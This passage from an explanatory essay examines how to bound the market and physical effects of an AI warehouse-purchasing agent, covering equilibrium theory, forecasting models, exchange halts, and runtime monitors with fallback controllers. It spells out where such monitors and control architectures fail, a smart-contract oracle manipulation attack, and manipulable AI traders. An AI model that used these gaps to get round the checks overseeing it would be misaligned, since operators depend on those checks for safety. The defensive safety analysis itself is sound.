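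This conclusion is narrower than some accounts suggest. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) describes excess demand as completely arbitrary under the standard assumptions of microeconomics. But Toda and Walsh list three kinds of assumption the theorem doesn't cover: numerical limits on people's preferences, restrictions on who owns what, and restrictions on the number of goods or people. Equilibrium is unique, for example, if a rise in the price of one good always increases demand for every other good. Several assumptions common in applied work also guarantee uniqueness.

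The arbitrariness also depends on keeping prices away from zero. Castro and Gothen (2025) show in *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* that as a good's price approaches zero, demand for it must grow without limit, while demand for each other good stays bounded. They also show that almost all economies in suitable classes have a finite number of equilibria. A cautious forecaster could in principle list them all, but the theorem doesn't limit how many there are or how far apart their prices lie.

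So the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem blocks both a forecast and a price bound when the modeller has only the general assumptions to work with, but not when there is good evidence about actual demand. If the owner could establish that a one-euro rise always reduces excess demand by at least 1,000 units, λ could never exceed a tenth of a cent, and the cap of 500 units would be enough. Proving only that the equilibrium is unique would not show that the cap is enough, because a unique equilibrium can still move a long way when excess demand barely responds to price.

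### When an equilibrium is too hard to find

Even with complete data on preferences, finding an equilibrium can be very hard. Computer scientists place the problem in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is as hard as any in the class.

Many of the early results concern games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) describes proofs that finding one is PPAD-complete, first for four players and then for two. The two-player result carries over to markets in which people want goods in fixed proportions, such as one lid for every box. Later work showed that finding approximate equilibria is also hard.

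Economists often model preferences with a single parameter ρ, which determines how readily people replace one good with another. If the relative price of a good rises by 1%, buyers reduce its relative quantity by about 1/(1 − ρ) percent. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis, 2012) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium with these preferences is PPAD-complete for any fixed ρ below −1, where the reduction is less than half a percent. Other researchers had already found efficient methods for the remaining cases, where the reduction is half a percent or more.

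These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as markets get larger. Small markets and those with a helpful structure may be easy. *Graphical Economics* presents a method that runs in polynomial time when the network of trading partners forms a tree, with no loops. *The Complexity of Coordination* reports that simple agents reached an equilibrium in reasonable time on a network where a few members have a great many connections.

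More computing power alone would not solve the problem for forecasters, because if no fast method can find an equilibrium, it is unclear why traders acting on local information would find it either. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) show in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no rule for how players adjust their strategies over time can meet some minimal conditions and lead to Nash equilibria in every game. This related result doesn't depend on computing speed. They conclude that Nash equilibria do not fully describe what players may do in the long run.

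These results weaken forecasts that assume equilibrium, but not those that extrapolate from past prices. One can still often limit a price without finding its equilibrium. Suppose cardboard sells for 50 euros a unit, and a manufacturer has promised to sell up to 5,000 units to anyone at 50.40. While that stock lasts, no informed buyer will pay more than 50.40, so an order of 500 units can't raise the price by more than 0.8%. Establishing this limit doesn't require a model of the other traders' preferences.

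### Trading without a central calculation

Real markets don't wait for anyone to compute an equilibrium. Axtell (1999), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, replaces the central calculation with repeated trades between pairs of people. He proves that this process settles after a number of trades proportional to

$$A\,N^2$$

where A is the number of traders and N the number of goods. With the same traders and a thousand times as many goods, the number of trades grows a millionfold, and many of them can take place at once. The factor for Shalizi's central plan was 30 billion.

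However, the process doesn't lead to the textbook outcome. In the published version of *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005), where small groups trade as well as pairs, the same good can sell at different prices, the trades redistribute wealth, and the outcome depends on who trades with whom and in what order.

Trading in pairs can also stop before every possible gain has been made. Starr and Goldman (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, distinguish allocations that no pair can improve from those that no group of any size can improve. Suppose Ana has pallets and would rather have tape, Ben has tape and would rather have film, and Carla has film and would rather have pallets. Each values their own goods a little and the third kind not at all. No two of them can both gain by trading, but all three would gain if they exchanged in a circle. Money can solve this problem. Separately,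 Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell assumes traders know a great deal about one another when they bargain.

Axtell's argument counters the claim that markets can't settle because equilibria are hard to compute. But it also implies that the outcome depends on the order of trades, which makes forecasting harder because the order has to be predicted too. Some bounds still hold whatever the order. For example, if people accept only trades that they correctly judge to be improvements, nobody's own trades leave them worse off than they began. That wouldn't protect a rival who has to pay more after the agent has bought the cheap stock. And since early trades change later ones, a limit on the immediate effect of each order the agent places can miss much of what the agent eventually causes.

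### When a new policy changes the pattern

The owner could estimate λ from years of past orders instead of deriving it from theory, but Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why this can fail. Economists at the time predicted the effects of new government policies from estimates of how households and firms had behaved in the past. Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change their behaviour and make the old estimates inapplicable.

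In the warehouse, λ depends partly on how sellers respond to the agent's buying policy π, so it is better written as λ(π). Suppose human buyers used to order at irregular times, and their records give a λ of a tenth of a cent. The agent then orders 500 units every Monday at nine. If the sellers notice, they might raise the price by a euro before the order arrives, which is a 2% increase when the old λ implied 1%. They might also bring extra stock on Mondays, which would make λ smaller. Nobody can tell from the records which will happen, because no buyer had followed this policy when the data were collected.

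Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy change leaves alone, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and to work out people's new behaviour from that. This is reasonable for an individual, but the modeller must then add individuals together, and the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that doing so guarantees little about their combined behaviour. Economists have often avoided the problem by treating the whole population as one typical household. Toda and Walsh explain that a population with standard preferences need not behave like any such household.

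The Lucas critique undermines any forecast of a new policy's effects that assumes old habits will continue, and any bound that relies on an estimate of λ from before the agent took over. It does not affect the cap of 500 units, the agent's limit of 44 euros on quotes, or a price bound that allows for every response the sellers can make. The manufacturer's promise to sell at 50.40 euros is useful for this reason, provided a court would enforce it even after the manufacturer had worked out the agent's routine.

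### A model that has to include itself

These problems become more serious if a model is used to guide a large part of an economy instead of one warehouse. In a comment on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan, Roman Leventov doubted that anyone could model markets, societies or ecosystems over long periods with reasonable accuracy. He added that such a system, once in use, becomes part of the civilisation it is supposed to model. He compared this difficulty to Gödel's theorems, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth about itself.

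The effect can arise without any central government. Suppose 20 warehouses use the same model, and each orders 500 units on the morning the model identifies as cheapest. Each order alone would move the price by 1%, but together they move it by 20%. A model built when only one warehouse used it would not account for the other 19.

A model can sometimes account for its own effects. Suppose it publishes a price forecast F, and traders respond so that the actual price is 30 + F/4 euros. A forecast of 40 then comes true, while a forecast of 44 leads to a price of 41. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's reactions are continuous and the price stays within some range. The comparison with Gödel therefore seems too strong for such cases. With many prices, though, a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point, like a market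 equilibrium, so it may be very hard to find, and there may be several.

If reactions can jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose sellers charge 44 euros whenever the forecast is below 42, and 38 euros otherwise. Any single number the model publishes will then be wrong, but the price will still be between 38 and 44 whatever it publishes. A model can include its own influence in a sound way by allowing for every output it might produce and every reaction that could follow, without having to predict its own output.

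Leventov's doubt is strongest over long periods, when such a bound becomes too wide to be useful. If a model starts the price of cardboard at 50 euros and allows it to rise or fall by up to 2% a month, the allowed range is about 39 to 63 euros after a year and about 4 to 540 euros after ten. Leventov suggested that people or language models could instead propose relatively short-term plans and bargain over them, using formal statements of what each party wants and won't accept. The range would stay narrow during each plan if someone measured the market again before it began.

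## What economic models can predict and bound

Central banks and governments forecast economies every few months despite these difficulties. Their tools include input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and equilibrium models, which calculate how forward-looking households and firms would respond to one another. Newer agent-based models simulate many individual households and firms that follow simple rules. These models have mostly been judged on their forecasts, but the warehouse's owner could also use an input-output table to calculate a bound by hand.

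### A bound on the effects of one order

Suppose an economy has two industries, cardboard and chemicals. Making one euro's worth of cardboard takes 20 cents' worth of cardboard and 40 cents' worth of chemicals, such as glue. Making one euro's worth of chemicals takes 30 cents' worth of cardboard, for packaging, and 10 cents' worth of chemicals. Each column of the matrix A is one industry's recipe:

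$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If final customers want the amounts d, the industries have to produce x = Ax + d, because they use up Ax themselves. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix and

$$(I-A)^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.67 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

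The left-hand column gives the effect of one extra euro of demand for cardboard. Cardboard output rises by 1.50 euros and chemical output by 0.67, because each order leads to further orders. Making the first euro of cardboard requires 0.20 euros of cardboard and 0.40 of chemicals, making those requires another 0.16 of cardboard and 0.12 of chemicals, and so on. If the agent orders 25,000 euros of cardboard (500 units at 50 euros each), cardboard output rises by 37,500 euros and chemical output by about 16,700.

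The table is out of date by the time anyone uses it, so suppose each coefficient may be up to 25% higher. The inverse equals I + A + A² + …, and no term in this sum can fall when a coefficient rises. The worst case therefore has all four coefficients at their upper limits:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.375 \\ -0.5 & 0.875 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.87 & 0.80 \\ 1.07 & 1.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

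One euro of demand for cardboard now raises the two outputs by at most 1.87 and 1.07 euros, so the agent's order raises them by at most about 46,700 and 26,700 euros. The bound gets looser as the range widens, as it does with intervals of probability.

| Coefficients may be higher by | Limit for cardboard | Limit for chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 1.87 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 1.85 |
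| 90% | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| 100% | none | none |

The owner can rule out the last two rows because cardboard makers would have to spend more than a euro on inputs for each euro of cardboard. The owner can also get a rougher bound without knowing the recipes. If no industry spends more than 75 cents on inputs per euro of output, each euro of extra demand can raise total output by at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or 4 euros.

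These bounds concern only how much the industries produce, and they leave out most of what happens in a market:

- Prices don't appear in the calculation, so it can't support the owner's 1% bound. If the mills are already working at full capacity, the order will raise the price or leave another customer without cardboard.
- Firms can substitute one input for another. A chemical company that switches from drums to boxes may take a coefficient outside its range.
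- Suppliers may borrow to expand and go bankrupt when the orders stop, but the table contains no debts.
- Other buyers may see the order and start hoarding cardboard, which adds demand that the owner didn't include in d.

### A forecast of the British lockdown

Modellers had serious difficulty with substitution during the pandemic. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models the British economy with an input-output table of 55 industries. On each simulated day, firms hire or fire workers, households and industries place orders, and industries produce as much as their workers and stocks allow. An industry that can't meet all its orders divides its output among its customers in proportion to their orders.

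If the model had assumed that every industry needs all its inputs in strictly fixed proportions, it would have predicted a collapse in steel output when restaurants closed, because steel companies buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and client dinners. The researchers therefore had industry analysts judge whether each industry could keep going for two months without each of its inputs. In the model, only a shortage of inputs judged critical limits production.

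On 21 May 2020, about halfway through the second quarter, researchers forecast that British GDP (the total value of what the country produces) would be 21.5% lower that quarter than at the end of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms had been a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had forecast 30%.

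The model did less well on individual industries. The original forecasts missed by 14 percentage points on average, and a version revised with hindsight still missed by 12. It failed for vehicle manufacturing and air transport, for example. The accuracy of the total also depended on balancing two uncertain inputs. With severe shocks and fixed production recipes, nearly the whole simulated economy collapsed, while mild shocks and easy substitution produced too small a recession. Success in a single quarter is weak evidence that modellers would find the right balance again.

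The fixed recipes are unrealistic, but they are the cautious choice for bounding lost output because they allow no substitution. But a bound that allows nearly everything to collapse rules out very little. Simpler input-output methods can fail to produce a feasible result when supply and demand fall at the same time. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) applied existing methods to German, Italian and Spanish data from the pandemic and obtained infeasible results.

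### Equilibrium models and central banks

The standard equilibrium model at central banks is the DSGE model, short for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium. It contains households that choose how much to work and spend, firms that set prices, and a central bank that sets interest rates by a rule. Everyone plans ahead, and their expectations are consistent with the model. Random shocks, such as a jump in productivity, disturb the economy. To make the calculation manageable, modellers usually find a steady state and approximate small departures from it with linear equations. This suppresses feedback, such as when falling house prices cause bank losses, banks lend less, and house prices fall further.

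Central banks don't rely on such a model alone. The Bank of England combines its equilibrium model, COMPASS, with at least 40 other models and the judgement of its policy committee, according to *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025). The Bank's inflation forecasts were much better than those from the paper's own statistical models up to three months ahead, but several of those models matched or beat the Bank at four to six months. Central banks, like other forecasters, struggled to predict the surge in inflation after COVID-19. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank's forecasts had large errors in this period but were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, so the benchmarks must have had large errors too.

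### Millions of simulated Austrians

Agent-based models drop the assumption that everyone plans optimally. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) represents every person and company in Austria by a simulated agent and divides the companies among 64 industries. Agents look for sellers, jobs and loans, and follow rules of thumb based on simple forecasts of growth and inflation. The researchers set tax rates, spending habits and much else from official statistics. They started the model in 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and used the average as the forecast.

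They compared it with a standard DSGE model and with a formula called AR(1), which predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's:

$$g_{t+1} = a + b\,g_t$$

The table gives the typical error for GDP in percent, calculated from their published comparisons. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

| Forecast horizon | AR(1) | DSGE | Agent-based | Agent-based, given actual trade and government spending |
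|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| 2 years | 2.12 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 1.03 |
| 3 years | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.97 | 1.26 |

The unaided models did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in how accurately they predicted GDP. Simulating the whole population thus predicted GDP about as well as a formula with two numbers, though the simulation also gives forecasts for separate industries. Some of these industry forecasts were poor. For real estate, the simulation's error three years ahead was 3.7 times that of a simple statistical model. The test was also easier than real forecasting because it used revised statistics, and because real forecasters have to wait four to five years for Austrian input-output tables.

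In the last column, the researchers gave the model the actual exports, imports and government spending. Its three-year error fell by more than half, so most of the error came from things the model takes as given. Even with this help, growth fell outside the model's 90% range in two of the 12 quarters the paper plots. That is reasonable for a 90% range, which should miss about one quarter in ten, but a sound bound would have to contain every quarter.

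The DSGE model and the simulation explain changes in GDP very differently, and the AR(1) formula doesn't explain them at all. If all three score equally well on forecasts, the owner can't use their accuracy to decide which one to trust about the effect of an order.

### Newer agent-based forecasts

Later models have improved on the Austrian one in some respects. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended it to 38 countries with more realistic rules and reported smaller errors, although no model in its Austrian example predicted investment well. *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) reports that a version for the euro area beat its benchmarks and predicted the onset of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. This would be an important advance, because a model that can produce a crisis by itself allows for behaviour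 that linear approximations exclude. But the researchers built the model knowing that the crisis had happened, so predicting a future crisis would be a stricter test.

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, tested a much smaller model with about 2,000 simulated workers and almost no data beyond one input-output table. Firms in the model open where they see unmet demand and close when their wealth turns negative. Over nine years in Austria, its forecasts of annual growth missed by 1.22 percentage points on average. In five years without a crisis they missed by 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster. That is impressive for a program that runs on a desktop computer, but forecasters don't know in advance which years will be free of crises. The same model overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year and French growth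 by 2.8.

Jaraiz also discards simulations that end in mass unemployment or a collapse of output, which made up as many as 8% of runs. Leaving them out makes sense if they are artefacts of a small simulation and the aim is to predict a normal year. For a safety bound, somebody would have to show that the discarded runs were artefacts, because the bound is supposed to rule out a real collapse.

*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) applies a verification method to one such simulation, a well-known agent-based model. Statistical model checking runs a simulation many times and estimates, with a stated confidence, how often a property holds. For example, if 500 independent runs contained no crash, one could be 95% confident that the chance of a crash was below about 0.6%. This bound applies only to the simulated economy, so the owner would still need evidence that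 the simulation can produce the kinds of crash that occur in real economies.

### Simulated households that use language models

Several groups have replaced the rules of thumb with language models that simulate the households. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict real households' behaviour and expectations. It drew 32 tasks from six American surveys, on topics such as spending, job changes and expected inflation, and gave 13 language models each household's background and recent history. Its baseline assumed that nothing changes.

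The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, reduced the error on numerical questions by 12.2% compared with this baseline. Gradient-boosted trees, an older machine-learning method trained on each task separately, reduced it by 19%. On questions about the probabilities people assign to events, no model beat the baseline. Extra training and combining 16 predictions for each answer reduced a small language model's numerical error by 24%, which made it more accurate than Fable 5.1.

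Some tasks involved predicting how households responded to events such as a tax rebate or a lost job. On these tasks, Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumes no response. The language models are therefore learning something about responses to policy, but most of the error remains. Random errors would shrink when a modeller added up millions of households. But Huang and colleagues also found systematic errors, with predictions too high on some tasks and too low on others, and those don't average out.

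A simulated economy can look realistic without predicting anything. *SimCity* (2025) reproduces several familiar economic patterns with language models as households, firms, government and central bank, but states that nobody has calibrated it to real data and that its results are not predictions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines two such patterns in an earlier simulation, EconAgent. One was Okun's law, by which output falls as unemployment rises. It appeared even when the simulated people followed no behavioural rule, because the simulation's accounting produced it. The other was the Phillips curve, a link between unemployment and inflation, which did depend on how the agents behaved.

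Itkin replaced each language model with a 12-parameter formula fitted to its decisions. If every agent reacts to the same economy-wide figure, such as inflation, the error from this replacement shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents. If agents react to their neighbours, it may not shrink at all. The method could help with verification, since people can audit a short formula much more easily than a language model. But because the formula imitates the language model, it will also reproduce any mistakes the model makes about people.

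Claims of success on past data need particular care, because a language model may remember a recession it has read about. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that its simulation caught 70.9% of yearly turning points, but doesn't say which data or years it used. Huang and colleagues checked for memorisation by testing on data released after most of their models' training had ended, and found no loss of accuracy.

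### Limits and halts on an exchange

An exchange is much easier to formalise than an economy, because computers match its orders by written rules and record every trade. One such rule, the position limit, caps how many contracts a trader may hold. An exchange can check it by adding up the trader's contracts, so software could provably reject any order that would exceed the cap. This bounds each trader's holdings, provided the exchange knows which accounts belong to the same trader. The limit doesn't bound the price, because many traders can buy at once without any reaching it.

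Trading halts limit price moves directly. For most large American stocks, the rules now forbid trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of that band. A program can enforce this whatever the traders do. But the band moves with the price, and ten successive falls of 5% lower the price by about 40%. A halt also doesn't ensure that anyone will want to buy when trading resumes.

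The United States introduced these bands after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. According to the regulators' joint report, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) bought many of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded about 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

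The selling program sold faster as trading volume rose, because its rule was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. Suppose 10,000 contracts normally change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the count reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500 in the next minute, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. The program never breaks its 9% rule, and each fast trader can keep its own holdings small.

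The futures price fell by about 5% in a few minutes, and the fall spread to shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments earlier, some at a cent a share. An automatic halt stopped futures trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Experts have disputed how much of the crash the selling program caused, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader who had been placing fake orders that day. Whichever explanation is right, checking each program against its own instructions would not have revealed the danger.

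The prospect of a halt can also change how people behave, as the Lucas critique would suggest. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, once after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the rule. The rule stopped trading at its thresholds as designed, but it may have made reaching them more likely.

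### Smart contracts and outside prices

A smart contract is a program that holds money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and pays it out by fixed rules. Its world is unusually well specified, since the ledger contains every balance and the code defines every permitted payment. Programmers can prove, for example, that a contract never pays out more than it holds. Many contracts also need facts from outside the ledger, such as prices, supplied by a data feed called an oracle.

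Suppose a contract lends up to 75% of the value of whatever a borrower deposits as security. A borrower who deposits 100 tokens worth 1 euro each should be able to borrow 75 euros. But the token trades in a thin market, so the borrower buys enough of it to push the reported price to 10 euros for a minute. The contract now values the deposit at 1,000 euros and lends 750. When the price falls back to 1 euro, the borrower keeps the loan and abandons the tokens, and the lenders lose 650 euros. The contract has still behaved as proved, because the proof concerns the *reported* value.

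Programmers can make this attack harder. If the contract uses the average price over the last hour, one minute at 10 euros raises the average to only 1.15 euros. The contract then lends at most 86.25 euros, which is less than the tokens are worth. An attacker with enough money could hold the price up for longer, so the owner has to estimate how much that would cost. A cap on total lending needs no such estimate. If the contract never lends more than 10,000 euros altogether, bad prices can't cause it to lose more than that on its loans. The warehouse agent's cap of 500 units works the same way, and both caps sometimes block profitable business.

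### Many AI agents in one market

Newer experiments have put several AI agents into markets with formal rules. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's classic 1962 experiment with language models as the traders. Eleven buyers each had a maximum price and eleven sellers each had a minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. Each trader was told its own limit, could see the offers and trades, and could trade once per round. Trading at the equilibrium price of $2.00 would produce six trades and the largest possible total gain.

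In Smith's experiment, people came close to this result within five rounds. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three language models, and none fully converged. The table shows results for the fifth round. Price spread is the typical distance from $2.00, as a percentage. The last column shows the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum.

| Traders | Number of trades | Price spread | Share of possible gains |
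|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they agreed on a price. Each was trying to maximise its own profit, as instructed, but together they missed many trades that would have benefited both sides. The experiment covered only three models in one kind of market, so it can't establish how AI traders behave in general, and newer models may do better. Still, it gives a clear reason not to use evidence from human markets to predict markets of AI agents.

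With a price spread of 11.7%, it would take about 550 independent trades to estimate the average price to within 1%, so an owner could hardly tell from a few trades whether the agent had broken the owner's 1% bound. Manipulation adds more variation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which studied AI agents in a simulated marketplace, found that some models were easier to manipulate than others, and that performance gaps between models widened as the market became more complex. An agent that stays within the bound with one set of trading partners might therefore break it with another.

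A simple calculation shows how agents that look safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose each agent responds to a 1% fall in the price by selling enough to push it down another 0.05%. If n agents do this, and then respond to the further fall as well, an initial fall of 1% grows to

$$\frac{1\%}{1 - 0.05\,n}$$

With one agent, the total is 1.05%, and the agent would probably pass a test. With ten agents the total is 2%, and with 19 it is 20%. With 20, the sum has no limit, just as the input-output bound has none when every coefficient doubles. The individual agent hasn't changed, so a proof that it adds at most 0.05% is still correct, but bounding the total also requires a proof about how many similar agents are trading and how they react.

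Agents built on the same language model may react alike, which would strengthen this kind of feedback. An exchange could test for this effect by running the same simulated market with one model and then with a mixture of models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses such a design. Some of its markets have 20 agents that share a model, and others have 24 agents split between two models.

Some bounds hold for any number of agents. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), 100 agents trade through a ledger that conserves money in every transaction, so no combination of trades can create money. Caps on quantity also add up. If 20 warehouses share a limit of 500 units a day and software caps each at 25, their total can't exceed 500 however they react to one another. The owner of one warehouse can't impose such a limit on competitors, so an exchange, a large supplier or a regulator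 would have to.

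## Runtime monitors, fallback controllers and restricted domains

Any world model of the warehouse will leave something out. The owner can watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a simpler controller before the error does harm. The owner can also restrict what the agent can touch, so that the model has less to cover.

### Raising the alarm in time

A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions while the agent runs. If they don't match, control passes to a fallback controller, a simple, trusted program that might, for example, stop every robot.

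Suppose a robot's motor must stay below 100 degrees. The monitor raises the alarm at 90 degrees, and the motor keeps warming for another 3 seconds before the fallback controller has cut the power. If the model is right that the motor warms by at most 2 degrees per second, it stops at 96. But if a jammed bearing, which the model leaves out, warms it by 4 degrees per second, it reaches 102, even though the monitor and the fallback controller both worked as designed. In general, the fallback is in time only if

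$$\text{speed of change} \times \text{delay} < \text{safety margin}$$

With a margin of 10 degrees and a delay of 3 seconds, the owner is protected against any rise slower than about 3.3 degrees per second. To cover a rise of 4 degrees per second, the alarm would have to sound below 88 degrees. The owner therefore still needs to know the fastest rate at which the motor can heat up. This limit, like the worst-case braking rate, is easier to establish than a list of every possible cause.

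A monitor can often give more warning if it checks readings against the model as well as the limit. If the bearing jams when the motor is at 60 degrees, the monitor measures a rise of 4 degrees in one second where the model allows 2. It raises the alarm at 64, and the motor stops at 76. If the bearing jams at 89 degrees, the extra check doesn't help and the motor still reaches 102.

More sensitive alarms also interrupt more work. A monitor that checks a robot ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, a fleet of 50 robots makes about 144 unnecessary stops per shift.

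### The simplex architecture

Control engineers have used this kind of arrangement for decades. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the original Simplex architecture, which was intended for process control, to about 20 years earlier. Simplex combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a baseline controller that has been proven safe. A verified decision module monitors the system and switches control between them. In the warehouse, the AI agent would be the advanced controller, and the baseline controller could be a short program that applies the brakes.

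The decision module has to check whether the baseline controller could still keep everyone safe after the agent's next command. Checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough, because a moving robot may be at a safe distance but already unable to stop in time. On the earlier figures, a robot has to start reacting when a person walking towards it is 4.3 metres away. If the decision module decides every half-second, the robot and the person can get 1.8 metres closer between decisions, so it must take over whenever they are less than 6.1 metres apart.

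Designing a baseline controller that engineers can prove safe is difficult when the system moves in complicated ways. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that proof. In their version neither controller has to be trustworthy, because the decision module checks a complete plan at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as driving forward for another half-second.
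2. The baseline controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, for example by braking to a halt and staying there.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to work out every state the plan could lead to. If they are all acceptable, it stores the plan in place of the old one. If not, or if the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
4. The decision module carries out the next command of whichever plan it now holds, and the cycle starts again.

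The decision module therefore always has a plan it has already checked. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe ones. The proof is by induction, since each step either continues a safe plan or replaces it with another safe one.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the robots would never leave their chargers. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the advanced controller stays fully in charge. Its commands must always leave a way back to safety, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. In one case study, neural networks flew simulated F-16 fighters across a circle. The networks caused a collision on their own, but with the black-box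 architecture all 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

Ammann recommends this approach for AI agents because the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead. The proof has to show only that the robot can still stop and that a stopped robot stays safe, not what the agent will do over a whole shift. Each check also starts from a new measurement, so the range of positions the model allows has little time to widen.

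The architecture protects the owner against a bad agent, but its decision module still relies on an accurate model of the brakes and the floor. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this requirement overly burdensome, because ordinary control theory also assumes an accurate model. That is reasonable for an aircraft when engineers have carefully measured how it moves. But if the model of a warehouse leaves out a wet floor, the decision module will approve plans that end in a collision.

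### ModelPlex

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for building monitors that screen the controller's decisions, as Simplex monitors do, and also check whether the physical system is behaving as the model allows. Engineers derive each monitor from the verified model, together with a proof that the monitor is correct.

The first step in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) is to prove that every run of the model is safe. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step of the model preserves, and that implies safety. For the robots, the invariant could be that each one can still stop before it comes within a metre of anyone.

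While the system runs, the monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have got from the first to the second. If α is one step of the model, x the variables and x⁺ their newly measured values, the condition is

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x^+ = x)$$

The angle brackets mean that at least one possible run of α ends with the variables at those values. For example, if a quantity can only grow in the model, readings of 2 and then 3 pass the test, while readings of 3 and then 2 fail it. A tool turns this condition into ordinary arithmetic in advance, so checking it takes little time. The safety proof applies only while the readings pass, so a fallback controller takes over when they fail.

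For ordinary software, it may be enough to monitor the safety bound itself and stop the program when it breaks that bound. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this doesn't work for a car, because a collision can't be undone. A rule such as "keep at least one foot from other cars" therefore becomes a stricter condition on the stopping distance, which depends on speed.

Suppose robots in the warehouse's model always brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. A robot braking from 2.0 metres per second should then slow to 1.8 or less after a tenth of a second. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the monitor measures 1.9 and raises the alarm. If the robot was braking for a person 4.3 metres away, the alarm comes too late, because on that floor the robot should have reacted at 6.9 metres, and the fallback controller uses the same brakes. But if the robot was making a routine stop with nobody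 nearby, the alarm is useful, because the fallback controller can slow every robot on that floor before anyone walks in front of one. The owner could schedule test stops to detect weak braking early.

Mitsch and Platzer's theorems treat bad commands differently from departures of the physical world from the model. If the monitor catches a bad command before it reaches the motors, the fallback controller can replace the command, and the safety proof applies again. If the physical world departs from the model, Mitsch and Platzer prove recovery only for a fallback that steps in where the departure begins, but the monitor can't detect the departure until it has had some effect.

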